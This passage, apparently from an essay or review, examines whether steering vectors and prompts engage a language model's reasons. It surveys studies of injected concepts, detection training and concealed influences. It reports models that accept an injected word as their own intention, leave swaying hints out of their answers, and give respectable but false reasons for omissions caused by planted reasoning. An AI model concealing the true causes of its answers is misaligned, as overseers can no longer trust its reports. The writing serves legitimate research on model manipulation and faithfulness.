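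The understanding test is whether the effect depends on the model's grasp of that content. Rewording or translating the warning should leave the effect roughly the same. Changing the warning to say that the patient's brother has the allergy should remove most of the effect, though nearly all the words stay the same. A vector has no wording to change, so researchers would have to vary the question and check whether the vector discourages penicillins without discouraging unrelated drugs.

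The revision test asks whether the effect would change if the model had grounds to think the consideration false or outweighed. For example, researchers could add to the prompt that the allergy test was a false alarm, or that the infection will kill the patient and no other drug works. The test concerns the information available to the model, since people also act on false beliefs. In Davidson's example, someone steps on another person's toes in revenge, and the belief that the other person did it first explains the act whether or not it is true. A convincing lie about an allergy can therefore pass the test, so the objection to it has to be that it is a lie. After Tony, the test has to use the consideration actually at issue.

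The capacity test is whether the model can still weigh everything else. Researchers would apply the influence, vary the patient's age, kidney function and wishes, and compare the changes in the model's answers with those of the unaltered model. They should look for a sensible pattern, because a model that rejected five times the normal dose but accepted six times would resemble the confused ticket buyer. Under Gorin's definition of rational capacities, they would also check whether the model can revise its beliefs logically, judge options against its beliefs and values, take in new information, and act on the resulting judgment.

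The capacity test differs from the other three because an influence can pass it without giving the model any reason. An influence that passes only this test has given the model no reason, though it may not have damaged the model's reasoning. Passing all four tests is good evidence that an influence engages the model's reasons, if the model has any.

### Six cases

The table gives predicted results for six kinds of influence on a model that can weigh considerations. The predictions are based on the descriptions of these influences, and a particular prompt or vector could give a different result.

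| Influence | Content | Understanding | Revision | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound argument in a prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Many examples of a persona, no argument | About the role only | Partly | Partly | Probably |
| Meaningless string that changes behavior | No | No | No | Depends on the string |
| Soft prompt | Sometimes | Unclear | Unclear | Varies |
| Vector that raises one conclusion whatever the input | No | No | No | Not on that conclusion, if strong |
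| Vector that makes the model attend more closely to evidence | No | No | No claim to revise | Yes, perhaps improved |

Even the sound argument passes only if the model responds to its reasoning. The model might instead respond to its length or confident tone, in which case long, confident nonsense would have worked as well. The understanding test would detect this.

The content of persona examples bears mainly on how the model is supposed to answer. A hundred nihilistic answers are good evidence that the conversation calls for a nihilist, but very poor evidence that life has no meaning. An instruction to drop the persona or a set of contrary examples might cancel their effect. An argument that life has meaning would be irrelevant, because the nihilistic answers gave no reason to think it doesn't.

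Soft prompts are hard to place because their numerical format doesn't determine which side of the line they fall on. Training can produce very different things in that format. Kongsomjit and colleagues translated one soft prompt into a description that mentioned five instruments, and that prompt seems to have carried information about its task. Another might improve a score by exploiting some quirk of the model.

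The vector that makes a model attend to evidence is hypothetical. A real vector with that label might only make the model write "considering the evidence" more often. But if a vector did work as described, it would improve how the model weighs reasons without adding a new reason.

Something similar could happen to people with brain implants. In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas imagine two patients. Maria has epilepsy, and her fear of seizures distorts her view of her situation. An implant prevents most of the seizures, which reduces her anxiety and improves her judgment. Robert has bipolar disorder and an implant that evens out his emotions. While he considers a stressful job far from his friends and therapist, the implant suppresses the anxiety that would have helped him see the risks, and he takes the job. Both implants act directly on the brain without offering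 an argument, but Maria's makes her better at responding to reasons and Robert's makes him worse at it.

The line therefore doesn't match the boundary between prompts and vectors. A meaningless string enters as text but fails wherever the vector for a fixed conclusion fails, and the two vectors have different effects on the model's ability to weigh evidence. However, neither vector in the table supplies a reason, and supplying one is much easier with text, so whether an influence is a prompt or a vector is still a useful rough guide to which side of the line it falls on.

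Some vectors do seem to supply content. In the experiment by Shih and colleagues, the model usually reasoned from the position that a vector supplied, even though it contradicted the written text. If the prompt had stated a false position, the model could have compared that claim with the earlier moves. The vector instead put the model in the state it would normally reach after working out the position itself. Such an influence engages the model's reasoning about what follows from a claim but bypasses its reasoning about whether to believe the claim, so the same influence may engage reasoning at one stage of a process and bypass it at another.

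### What the belief theory adds

In Bigelow and colleagues' theory, steering changes the prior odds of a concept, and examples in a prompt act as evidence. This lets us express part of the distinction in numbers. Suppose a model gives even odds that a drug is safe for a patient. A test result that is nine times as probable if the drug is unsafe would lower the odds of safety to 1 to 9, or a 10% chance. If a steering vector had first raised the odds of safety to 9 to 1, the same result would lower them to even, or a 50% chance.

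The steered model ends up with a different view from the unsteered model, but evidence shifts the odds by the same factor in both. The steered model therefore passes at least a simple version of the capacity test. The vector's contribution fails the revision test because, under the theory, it does not depend on the input.

With a stronger vector, a model can be receptive to reasons but barely reactive to them. If the vector raises the odds of safety to 999 to 1, the bad result reduces them to 111 to 1, and the probability falls only from 99.9% to 99.1%. On the log-odds scale, the model has responded to the evidence as fully as before, but in practice it will almost always give the same answer. Researchers who looked only at the shift in odds would conclude that the model could still weigh evidence, though a doctor who depended on its advice would disagree. A reasonable test of that capacity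 has to measure whether evidence of realistic strength can still change what the model does.

The imaginary vector for attention to evidence would instead change how far a given piece of evidence moves the odds. If it doubled the effect on the log-odds scale, the test result would count as 81 to 1 against the drug instead of 9 to 1, and a model starting from even odds would end at about 1.2%. That would improve a model that underrates test results but introduce a new kind of error in one that already weighs them correctly. The theory's equation has no term for such a vector, since steering enters it only as an addition to the prior.

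The equation is also limited because it counts the examples in a prompt without representing their content. Under the Bayesian interpretation, the evidence an example provides depends on its content, but researchers would still have to test this by including examples that disagree with the persona. The theory makes the distinction more precise, but it can't show which influences a model understands.

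### A line with a wide border

The results of all four tests come in degrees. A model might half understand a warning, or respond to a correction only when it is long. Fischer and Ravizza accept something similar for people. They say that everyone makes mistakes, and that it is a matter of judgment how regular someone's recognition of reasons must be.

The line doesn't have to be sharp. A sound argument is very different from a random string, even though there are borderline cases. Differences of degree are a bigger problem for a rule, such as a ban on influences that bypass a model's reasons, because someone would have to choose a threshold and the tests don't provide one. They also provide no way to compare an influence that does slightly badly on all four with one that fails a single test completely.

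Noggle's question about which reasons count also applies here. Suppose a system prompt tells the model to discuss amoxicillin only as an exam question and to ignore the patient's allergies. If the user then mentions an allergy and the model ignores it, the model may be either failing to respond to a reason or correctly giving the instruction priority. The revision test can measure the lack of change, but interpreting it requires a view about which reasons should outweigh others.

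### Which parts count as the mechanism

A model with a strong vector for one conclusion hardly responds to reasons on that subject, though it may respond to them very well without the vector. Whether the steered model's answer came from a responsive mechanism therefore seems to depend on whether we count the vector as part of the mechanism, so we could apparently choose either verdict.

Fischer and Ravizza's theory faces a version of this problem in thought experiments based on Harry Frankfurt's work. In one from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Zappa plays the banjo because he wants to. A demon, Jerry Garcia, also wants him to play, and will take control of him if he shows any sign of stopping. Even if Jimi Hendrix asked him to switch to guitar, Zappa would end up playing the banjo. But Jerry never has to do anything, so Zappa seems to play freely. Fischer solves this by looking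 at the mechanism that actually produced the playing. Jerry wasn't part of it, so we can remove him and ask what Zappa would have done if Hendrix had asked him to switch.

A developer could build something like Jerry with a steering vector that switches on only if a model is about to recommend a drug. On one occasion the model reads a warning about an allergy and advises against the drug by itself, so the vector stays off. The model couldn't have recommended the drug, but its answer came from a process that responded to the warning. On another occasion there is no warning, the model starts to recommend the drug, and the vector changes its answer. The advice is the same, but this time the vector helped produce it, so an explanation of the advice has to include the vector.

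This gives a principled rule for many cases, which is to include whatever was active in producing the answer. The rule is less helpful for system prompts, because they are always active. We could regard "Recommend caution with antibiotics" as one of the considerations the model weighs or as part of the apparatus that weighs them, and the revision test would apply to different things on each view. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio argues that theories like Fischer's don't need mechanisms at all, because the actual causes of an action include the absence of reasons against it. For example, Zappa plays partly because Hendrix didn't ask him to stop. Her proposal would still require us to find out which missing reasons would have made a difference to the model.

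### A vector distilled from an argument

Researchers can average the effect of an instruction into a vector, and they could do the same with an argument. They might compute a difference in means from many versions of the case against giving penicillin to allergic patients, then add it to the activations of a model that was never given any of them. If the steered model became properly cautious, the vector would have kept the argument's effect but perhaps lost its content. Because the vector was derived from reasons, it might seem to engage reasons too.

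Philosophers have long disagreed about whether the origin of a mental state matters to free will. The supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* distinguishes properties that depend only on how something is now, such as weight, from those that depend on its history. For example, a perfect copy of a dollar bill is counterfeit because of who printed it. Some philosophers think that freedom and responsibility also depend on history, so a character implanted by a manipulator doesn't count as the person's own. Frankfurt thought instead that if a manipulator gave someone a new character, that person would be responsible for acting on it.

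The dispute resembles the one about prompts and vectors, because much of it concerns an argument from a series of similar cases. Derk Pereboom describes four murderers. Scientists control the first one's brain from moment to moment, and they programmed the second long before the crime. The third was strongly indoctrinated as a child, and the fourth grew up normally in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between each case and the next, and concludes that none of the four is responsible. His opponents either say that some difference in history matters or accept that some of the manipulated murderers are responsible. Similarly, one could move from an argument in a prompt to a soft prompt and then to a vector in small steps, none of which seems to matter.

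An influence's history seems irrelevant to whether it engages a model's reasons. Suppose a random search happened to find the same numbers as the distilled vector. The model would process both vectors identically, so it would be strange to say that only one of them gave it a reason. A vector's origin may still matter for judging the developer, just as motives matter for judging Gorin's would-be liar.

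We can then test the distilled vector like any other influence. If the steered model drops its caution when told that the allergy test was a false alarm, and draws the right conclusion about the alert bracelet, the vector has preserved some of the argument's content. If the model stays cautious regardless, the vector has preserved only the conclusion. People often remember conclusions after forgetting the arguments for them. Someone may remember never to give a dog grapes but not why. Their belief had a good source, but without the reason they can't easily tell what evidence should change it.

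If a developer reproduced the argument's effect exactly at each token and kept recomputing it, it would respond to corrections too. But the original model would have to read the argument and the corrections each time, so the reasoning would still happen, partly in a separate run. Old additions replayed without updates can't respond to a correction that arrived after they were recorded.

### Why the tests need behavior

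Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that concluding that a vector changed a model's belief requires evidence about how the model behaves in a wide range of situations. A researcher might find a direction inside the model that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and show that a vector moves "penicillin is dangerous for this patient" toward the true side. On their view, the researcher would still need the behavioral evidence to conclude that the vector changed a belief.

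Much of this research uses probes, which are small classifiers trained to predict a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from a model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information matching the labels in its training data. But those labels might also match a different property, such as whether experts widely believe the sentence. Some early truth probes also failed when sentences contained a negation. Later work has found truth directions that generalize better, so this problem may be partly solvable.

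Friedman and Duede's main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A defense lawyer may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of the trial without believing it. Inside a model, both states might influence the output, fit with other states and appear across many subjects. To tell them apart, philosophers look at how each responds when circumstances change, which an ordinary probe doesn't measure. A belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the practical stakes change, while an acceptance can change with the stakes.

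They compare the situation to research on weakly electric fish, which use electric fields to communicate and to find things in the dark. Scientists first studied the fish with signals that covered the whole body. They didn't realize that prey produce much narrower signals until they observed how the fish hunted. When they then tried narrow signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism in the nervous system that they would have missed without studying the behavior.

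For language models, Friedman and Duede suggest varying the training and fixed instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools the model can use, and how much of the earlier conversation it retains. This would make the four tests much harder to pass. A vector for caution might make a model advise against amoxicillin in a chat, yet have no effect when the model fills in the prescription as an agent. The vector would then have changed what the model says about the drug, but little else that a belief about the allergy should affect.

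Friedman and Duede don't reject research on internal mechanisms, and the conditional vector shows why researchers need evidence from both behavior and internal mechanisms. With that vector installed, the model advises against the drug whether or not it has read a warning, so no number of conversations could show which answers came from the warning and which from the vector. A record of when the vector switched on would show this. Researchers could then remove the vector and vary the warning to see how the model responds to it.

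## Whether a model can notice, assess and resist each kind of influence

If a doctor types that a patient is allergic to penicillin, the sentence stays in the model's input, where the model can quote it, compare it with the rest of the record and decide that it is probably a mistake. A steering vector for caution adds no text that the model could quote. The four tests of engaging reasons measure only how a model's answers change, so a model could pass them without knowing what had influenced it. In practice, though, an influence is much easier to judge once it has been noticed. Fonseca Rivera and Africa point out in *Steering Awareness* (2025) that people who use steering in safety tests usually assume the model can't tell it is being steered.

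### Planting a concept and asking about it

Concept injection is a way to check that assumption. An experimenter adds the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and asks the model about its internal state. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tried this on nine Claude models made by his employer, Anthropic. To get a vector for "bread", he recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. In the test prompt, he told the model that a researcher would inject "thoughts" on some trials, then asked whether it detected one.

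A response counted as a success only if the model said yes, named the concept, stayed coherent, and claimed to detect something before it wrote the concept's name. The last condition matters because a model that has already started writing about bread can infer the injected concept from its own answer. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the public Claude models claimed to detect one. The vectors also didn't make Opus 4.1 say yes to unrelated questions whose answer was no, so a general tendency to agree doesn't explain the result.

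Still, the best models failed about four times in five. Weak injections often went unnoticed, and strong ones produced rambling or garbled text. In one failure, Lindsey injected a vector for "ocean" and the model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The vector had affected the answer, but the model denied detecting it. The warning in the prompt, which models don't get in ordinary use, also made detection much more likely. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

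Since the vectors come from text prompts, an injection might make the model hallucinate extra text. Lindsey tested this by giving a model a sentence and injecting an unrelated word over the sentence's tokens. He then asked the model either to say what word it was thinking about or to copy out the sentence. All the models did both well above chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. So models can, at least sometimes, distinguish an injected concept from the text they were given. Removing the words "Answer immediately" from the prompt made the Opus models do much worse, so Lindsey treats the result as proof that the ability exists, not as a measure of how general it is.

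### Accepting a word it never chose

Users of some models can write the beginning of the model's answer, which is called prefilling. Lindsey showed Claude a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled an unrelated word such as "bread" as the answer. He then asked whether Claude had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Opus 4.1 usually answered that it had not meant to say the word, and apologized.

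He then repeated the conversation but added the vector for "bread" to the activations over the original sentence, before the forced answer. This time the model often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason why bread had come to mind. Injecting another word worked less well. Injecting "bread" after the forced answer, while the model read the question about whether it had meant the word, didn't have a similar effect.

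Opus 4.1 seems to judge whether it wrote a word itself partly by checking whether its earlier activations were already heading toward that word. This is normally good evidence that the model wrote the word, because activations heading toward "bread" usually do lead it to write "bread". But an experimenter can produce the same evidence by adding a vector to the activations. Ye and colleagues found that the most effective vectors capture what a model is about to do, and Lindsey took his from that stage, right before the model answers. That may be why the model mistakes them for its own intention.

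Being able to notice influences gives a model only limited protection against steering, because the vector can alter the record the model would use to check for interference. Suppose a man can't remember agreeing to a meeting, so he looks in his diary. If someone has forged an entry in his handwriting, he will conclude that he agreed, and may even come up with a reason. A forged letter from a colleague would be less dangerous, because he could still ask whether the colleague wrote it and whether it was true.

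None of this requires the model to have intentions in the full human sense, since the check could be as simple as comparing a word with earlier activations. A sentence about baking would presumably also lead the model to accept "bread" as its own answer, but anyone reading the conversation could see where the word came from.

### Noticing that something is wrong, but not what

A model that reports an injected thought might be detecting only that its state is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in Lindsey's design the model's state was unusual only in trials with an injection, so detecting an injection and detecting an unusual state would lead to the same answers. They added trials that influenced the model through text, such as "You are obsessed with X," without directly changing its activations.

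Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B did well on the original test, but they also often reported an injected thought when they were being manipulated by text instead. This is only weak evidence that they can't tell the two apart, because the only other answer available was that nothing had happened. Stronger evidence comes from a version of the test that added manipulation by text as a third answer. Llama performed near chance and leaned toward reporting an injection, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention. Gemma-3-27B also failed.

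Singh and colleagues conclude that success on Lindsey's test doesn't establish that a model monitors its own states. A simple program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers got too large, and that wouldn't be self-knowledge. They don't claim that the models lack the ability, and they think training could probably teach models to distinguish the two kinds of influence. Their test asked only for a label. A model that mislabels the trial might still be able to quote the sentence about being obsessed and call it silly, which it can't do with a vector.

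In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) found that even models that notice an injection often can't identify the injected concept. They injected 821 concepts into two very large open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B claimed to detect an injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in no more than 13.9% at any layer. About three quarters of its wrong guesses were "apple". One would expect wrong guesses to resemble the injected concept if the model had partial access to it, but they didn't.

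They also had the model say the concept's name for no apparent reason while it was acknowledging the instructions, before the injection. This improved identification much more than detection, which suggests that the two abilities rely on different processes. Qwen's reports call for caution, however, because at one setting it also agreed 29% of the time that it now felt as though it had hands. It reported injections more often than that at the same setting, so Lederman and Mahowald think a real effect remains.

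*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a two-stage process by which Gemma-3-27B detects an injection. Gemma has internal features that push it to answer "no" by default, and an injection activates earlier features that suppress them. Naming the injected concept depends on largely separate mechanisms in later layers, which fits Lederman and Mahowald's results. The version of Gemma without chat training reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. Another model, OLMo, first became able to tell the difference when developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

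Chat training may also hide part of the ability. Removing the direction that makes Gemma refuse requests raised its detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarm rate from zero to 7.3%. Perhaps models that learn to refuse requests also learn to deny having thoughts.

Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found a similar gap between what a model detects internally and what it outputs. They applied a steering vector to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed it before asking about it, so the model could detect the injection only through the keys and values stored for the earlier tokens. Without further context, the model gave "yes" a probability of 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. After a document explaining how a model might access its earlier states, the probabilities were 39.9%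 and 0.8%. A few layers before the output, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% after an injection, but the last layers suppressed it.

The effect of such documents is hard to predict. The same text lowered the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from about 75% to 38%. With a vaguely worded question, Qwen did best when given meaningless filler. It also did about as well when the prompt falsely stated that researchers might have retrained its weights, so it evidently couldn't identify what they had done to it.

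This kind of awareness doesn't help a model much in assessing an influence. Someone who realizes that her drink has been spiked, without knowing what with, can decide to distrust her judgment for the evening, but she can't work out which of her opinions to correct. Even a model that correctly names "penicillin" has learned only the vector's topic, not a claim it could check, such as that the patient is allergic.

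### Newer models and pictures

Lindsey tested no model newer than Opus 4.1, and the follow-ups used open models, so these studies don't show how well more recent Claude models would do. Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (*Did I See It or Think It?*, November 2026) ran the test on six open models that also process images, some of them fairly new. Each model had to report what it saw, whether anyone had injected a thought, and what the thought was.

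Only Gemma-3-27B did convincingly well. When asked about its thoughts while looking at a plain gray image, it named the injected concept, without claiming to see it, in 35% of trials. Under the same steering, it named the concept in only 3% of trials when asked for the first word that came to mind, so the question about thoughts made a real difference. Qwen3.5-35B, though newer, reported the exact concept in 6% of trials, less often than it produced the word when asked for any word.

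When the image showed some other object, Gemma's success rate fell from 35% to 3%. Doubling the usual injection strength also changed the kind of error it made. In 51% of trials, it reported the concept as something visible in the gray image. In a separate test with ordinary photographs, injected objects appeared in up to 87% of the captions. This error is worse than failing to notice the injection, because a model that mistakes an injected dog for one in the image has no reason to check for an injected concept and will treat the dog as evidence about the world.

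### Training a model to notice

Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven open models to report steering. They used vectors for 500 concepts and included trials with random noise, with no injection, and with prompts that suggested the wrong concept. Then they tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, detected 95.5% of the injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models reported an injection when there was none.

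But the models had learned to recognize a particular kind of vector. Detection stayed high for vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the ones used in training and fell almost to zero for those that didn't, even when they were the same length. An experimenter who knew about the training could probably avoid detection by computing the vector differently. The training also lowered Gemma-2-9B's score on a set of school math problems from 83% to 13%, though a slightly weakened version of the training recovered some of the loss without hurting detection.

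The researchers then used vectors to push five of the models toward wrong answers to factual questions. All five were easier to steer after being trained to recognize steering. Gemma gave the targeted wrong answer in 40% of trials, compared with 14% before the training. In Bigelow and colleagues' theory, steering adds a fixed amount to the log odds of an answer, so a model that could determine the amount could in principle resist steering by subtracting it.

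Part of this gap comes from how the researchers measured success. Under strong steering, the untrained models often produced nonsense instead of the targeted wrong answer, which made them look more resistant than they were. The trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also made the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model less safe in general, raising its compliance with harmful requests from 1% to 23% even without steering. These models were trained only to report what they detected, not to act on it, and the experiment shows that a model that can report steering doesn't automatically resist it.

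### Recovering in the middle of an answer

Some models resist without such training. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, while steering them toward an unrelated topic at every token of the answer. Llama-3.3-70B, steered toward body positions, began its explanation of probability with standing, sitting and lying down. Then it wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The second attempt was much better, though it included an irrelevant law of optics.

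Another language model divided the answers into attempts and scored them. Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of runs, and both restarted and improved in 3.8% of runs. The four smaller models did so in less than 1%. No model restarted in nearly 8,000 runs without steering. When the prompt told Llama to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, it restarted in 31.7% of runs, and both restarted and improved in 14.8%. So an instruction in the prompt can help a model resist steering.

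A control experiment suggests that Llama was reacting to its own off-topic text rather than sensing the vector. The researchers gave an unsteered Llama the off-topic openings that steering had produced, as the start of its own answer. The unsteered model restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% for the steered model in the matching test. When it restarted, its answer improved about 95% of the time, against about 50% under steering. Reading the off-topic text is evidently enough to prompt a correction, and the vector makes the correction harder.

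On this account, the model notices the vector's effect on its own output. This works when someone steers an answer about probability toward body positions, because the result is obviously wrong. If a vector steered a model toward recommending a slightly worse drug, the answer would read like any other medical advice, so the model would have nothing strange to notice.

Reading doesn't explain everything, though, because after a restart the model has to stay on topic while the vector keeps pushing. McKenzie and colleagues measured how relevant the steered model's text was under three conditions. The average score was about 9 when the model started from nothing, 30 when it continued from an on-topic passage of similar length, and 55 when it continued from its own correction. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for roughly half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the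 correction or from some internal process that opposes the vector. The researchers found 26 internal features that are active around corrections, and switching them off cut successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8% of runs, but they don't go as far as calling these features a monitoring system.

Training a smaller Llama on examples of self-correction, to teach it to recover, made it restart more often, but the restarts were no more successful. It seems to have learned to say "wait, that's not right" better than it learned to correct itself.

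*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a forum post, reports a small test of whether larger models resist false facts. Gemma 3 models were steered with a vector made from the words "owl" and "hawk" and asked what type of bird a caracara is (a falcon). The vector could make the smaller models say "owl", but the larger ones became incoherent first. The test measured general damage with five simple coding questions, and included two further factual questions for the three smallest models only.

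This evidence is thin, as the author and several commenters acknowledge. The vector came from a single pair of words, and a better one might have worked. Fonseca Rivera and Africa did steer a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model into giving targeted wrong answers in 21% of trials before training it to detect steering. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* also suggests that larger models may store facts more redundantly. If so, they could resist a vector without noticing it.

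### Hints that go unmentioned

Prompts don't do especially well either by the standard just applied to vectors. Researchers usually test them by asking a model a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether 12 open models that write out their reasoning acknowledge the hints that change their answers. The hints included an opinion from a Stanford professor, a supposed answer key, and a claim that the model had chosen that answer in an earlier conversation. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them, according to the main judge, which was another language model. The rate for individual models ranged from about 40% to 90%.

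The figure depends heavily on the method. A second way of classifying the same answers gave 82.6%. An earlier study by Chen and colleagues found rates of only 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, which reached 74.8% in Young's tests, perhaps because his hints were more explicit.

The models were least likely to acknowledge the false claim that they had given the answer before, mentioning it only 35.5% of the time. This is a little like Lindsey's experiment with "bread", since both manipulations give the model false evidence about its own past. One of Young's hints added no words and only reordered the options so that the target came first. This rarely worked, but when it did, the prompt contained no sentence that the model could have quoted or disputed.

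A model may notice a hint without mentioning it. These models produce reasoning before they answer the user, and Young searched both the reasoning and the answers for words related to the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), which uses the same experiment, found this kind of mismatch in 55.4% of the cases where a hint had worked. Keyword searches are crude, because a model can mention a professor without relying on the professor's opinion. But the gap is so large that many of the models must have registered the hint and then left it out of their answers.

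Where the reasoning doesn't mention the hint either, it is less clear what happened. *Thought Branches* (2025) lists several possibilities. The hint might cause a reasoning error the model would otherwise have caught, or it might slightly bias many steps, with the effect building up without ever appearing in words. The second possibility seems a lot like the effect of a steering vector.

Text can also pass for the model's own thinking. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. They asked, for example, for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and planted the thought that the model should avoid Einstein. Some of the planted reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were fairly plausible. Without them, the models included the expected item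 over 99% of the time. Afterward, the researchers asked why the item was missing:

| Model | Left the item out (extreme reason) | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 5% | 35% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92% | 18% | 71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 92% | 1% | 14% |

The models usually gave a respectable reason, such as wanting to cover a range of fields, instead of the planted one. The researchers seem to have asked the question in every run, including those where the model had listed the item anyway, so the true disclosure rates may be somewhat higher. Even so, the models rarely admitted to the extreme reasons.

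In a smaller comparison, Hao and colleagues put the same sentence in three places. In the user's message, the model treated it as the user's request. In the system prompt, the model attributed it to the assistant's reasoning but didn't adopt it. The model wrote that it should avoid the item, as if it had decided this itself, only when the sentence was placed in its reasoning. So inserted words can pass for a model's own deliberation, much as the effect of a vector can pass for its own intention. This depends on whether someone can write in a place that the model normally fills by itself, which both methods allow.

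Text still has one advantage. Even when a model's explanation leaves out a hint, the hint is still there in the input. A user who suspects that the professor's opinion swayed the model can point to it and ask whether professors are ever wrong, and the model can reconsider. With a steering vector, only someone with access to the model's internals could know what to point to. Prompts allow a model to assess what is influencing it, but models often don't do this, or don't tell the user when they do.

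### The same influence by both routes

A direct comparison would use a prompt and a steering vector to exert the same influence on a model, then present the same counterargument in both cases. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment, though several come close. Singh and colleagues pushed models toward the same concepts with both methods but tested only whether the models could tell which method had been used. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) combines steering with system prompts that demand the opposite behavior, such as one telling the model never to let users change it, but these prompts give orders rather than arguments.

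Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted false facts in models by several methods and measured, among other things, how well the facts held up when the models were challenged directly. Neither simple prompting nor targeted editing implanted the facts deeply. But targeted editing changes a model's weights, so the result is weak evidence about a vector added while the model runs.

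Researchers could run the missing experiment by asking a model whether to give a patient amoxicillin. In one condition, the prompt says that the patient is allergic to penicillin. In the other, the researchers leave that sentence out and add a vector made from many such warnings to the model's activations. They would choose the vector's strength so that both methods raise the probability of "no" by the same amount, say from 20% to 70%, while keeping the answers equally coherent. Otherwise, a difference in how the model responds to the counterargument might only mean that one method had a stronger initial effect.

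All the models would then receive a statement that the patient has no drug allergies and that an earlier test wrongly suggested one. This wording makes sense even without the warning. A model with neither the warning nor the vector has to receive the statement too, because it might change the advice by itself. Some runs should contain an irrelevant sentence of the same length instead, in case any extra text weakens the effect.

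Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correction leaves the uninfluenced model at 20%, brings the prompted model down to 25%, and leaves the steered model at 65%. Before the correction, the prompt and the vector each raised the log odds by about 2.23. Afterward, the prompted model is 0.29 above the uninfluenced one and the steered model is 2.01 above it. The prompt would have lost 87% of its effect and the vector only 10%.

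That result would be suggestive, but it could occur simply because ordinary steering continues after the correction. The researchers should therefore also try adding the vector only at a few early tokens, as Zhu and Zhu did. They should also test a vector trained to copy the warning's effect, since a plain difference in means may lose too much of the warning's content.

The most useful addition would be a prompt that orders the model to advise against penicillin without giving a reason. If the correction undid the effect of the warning but not of the order, then being text wouldn't be enough to make an influence open to argument.

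The researchers could also tell the steered model that someone has used a vector to make it more cautious about penicillin, for a reason that turned out to be false. If that worked as well as the correction did for the prompted model, a developer could remove much of the difference between prompting and steering by disclosing the steering. If it didn't, the model would be unable to counteract the steering even with this information.
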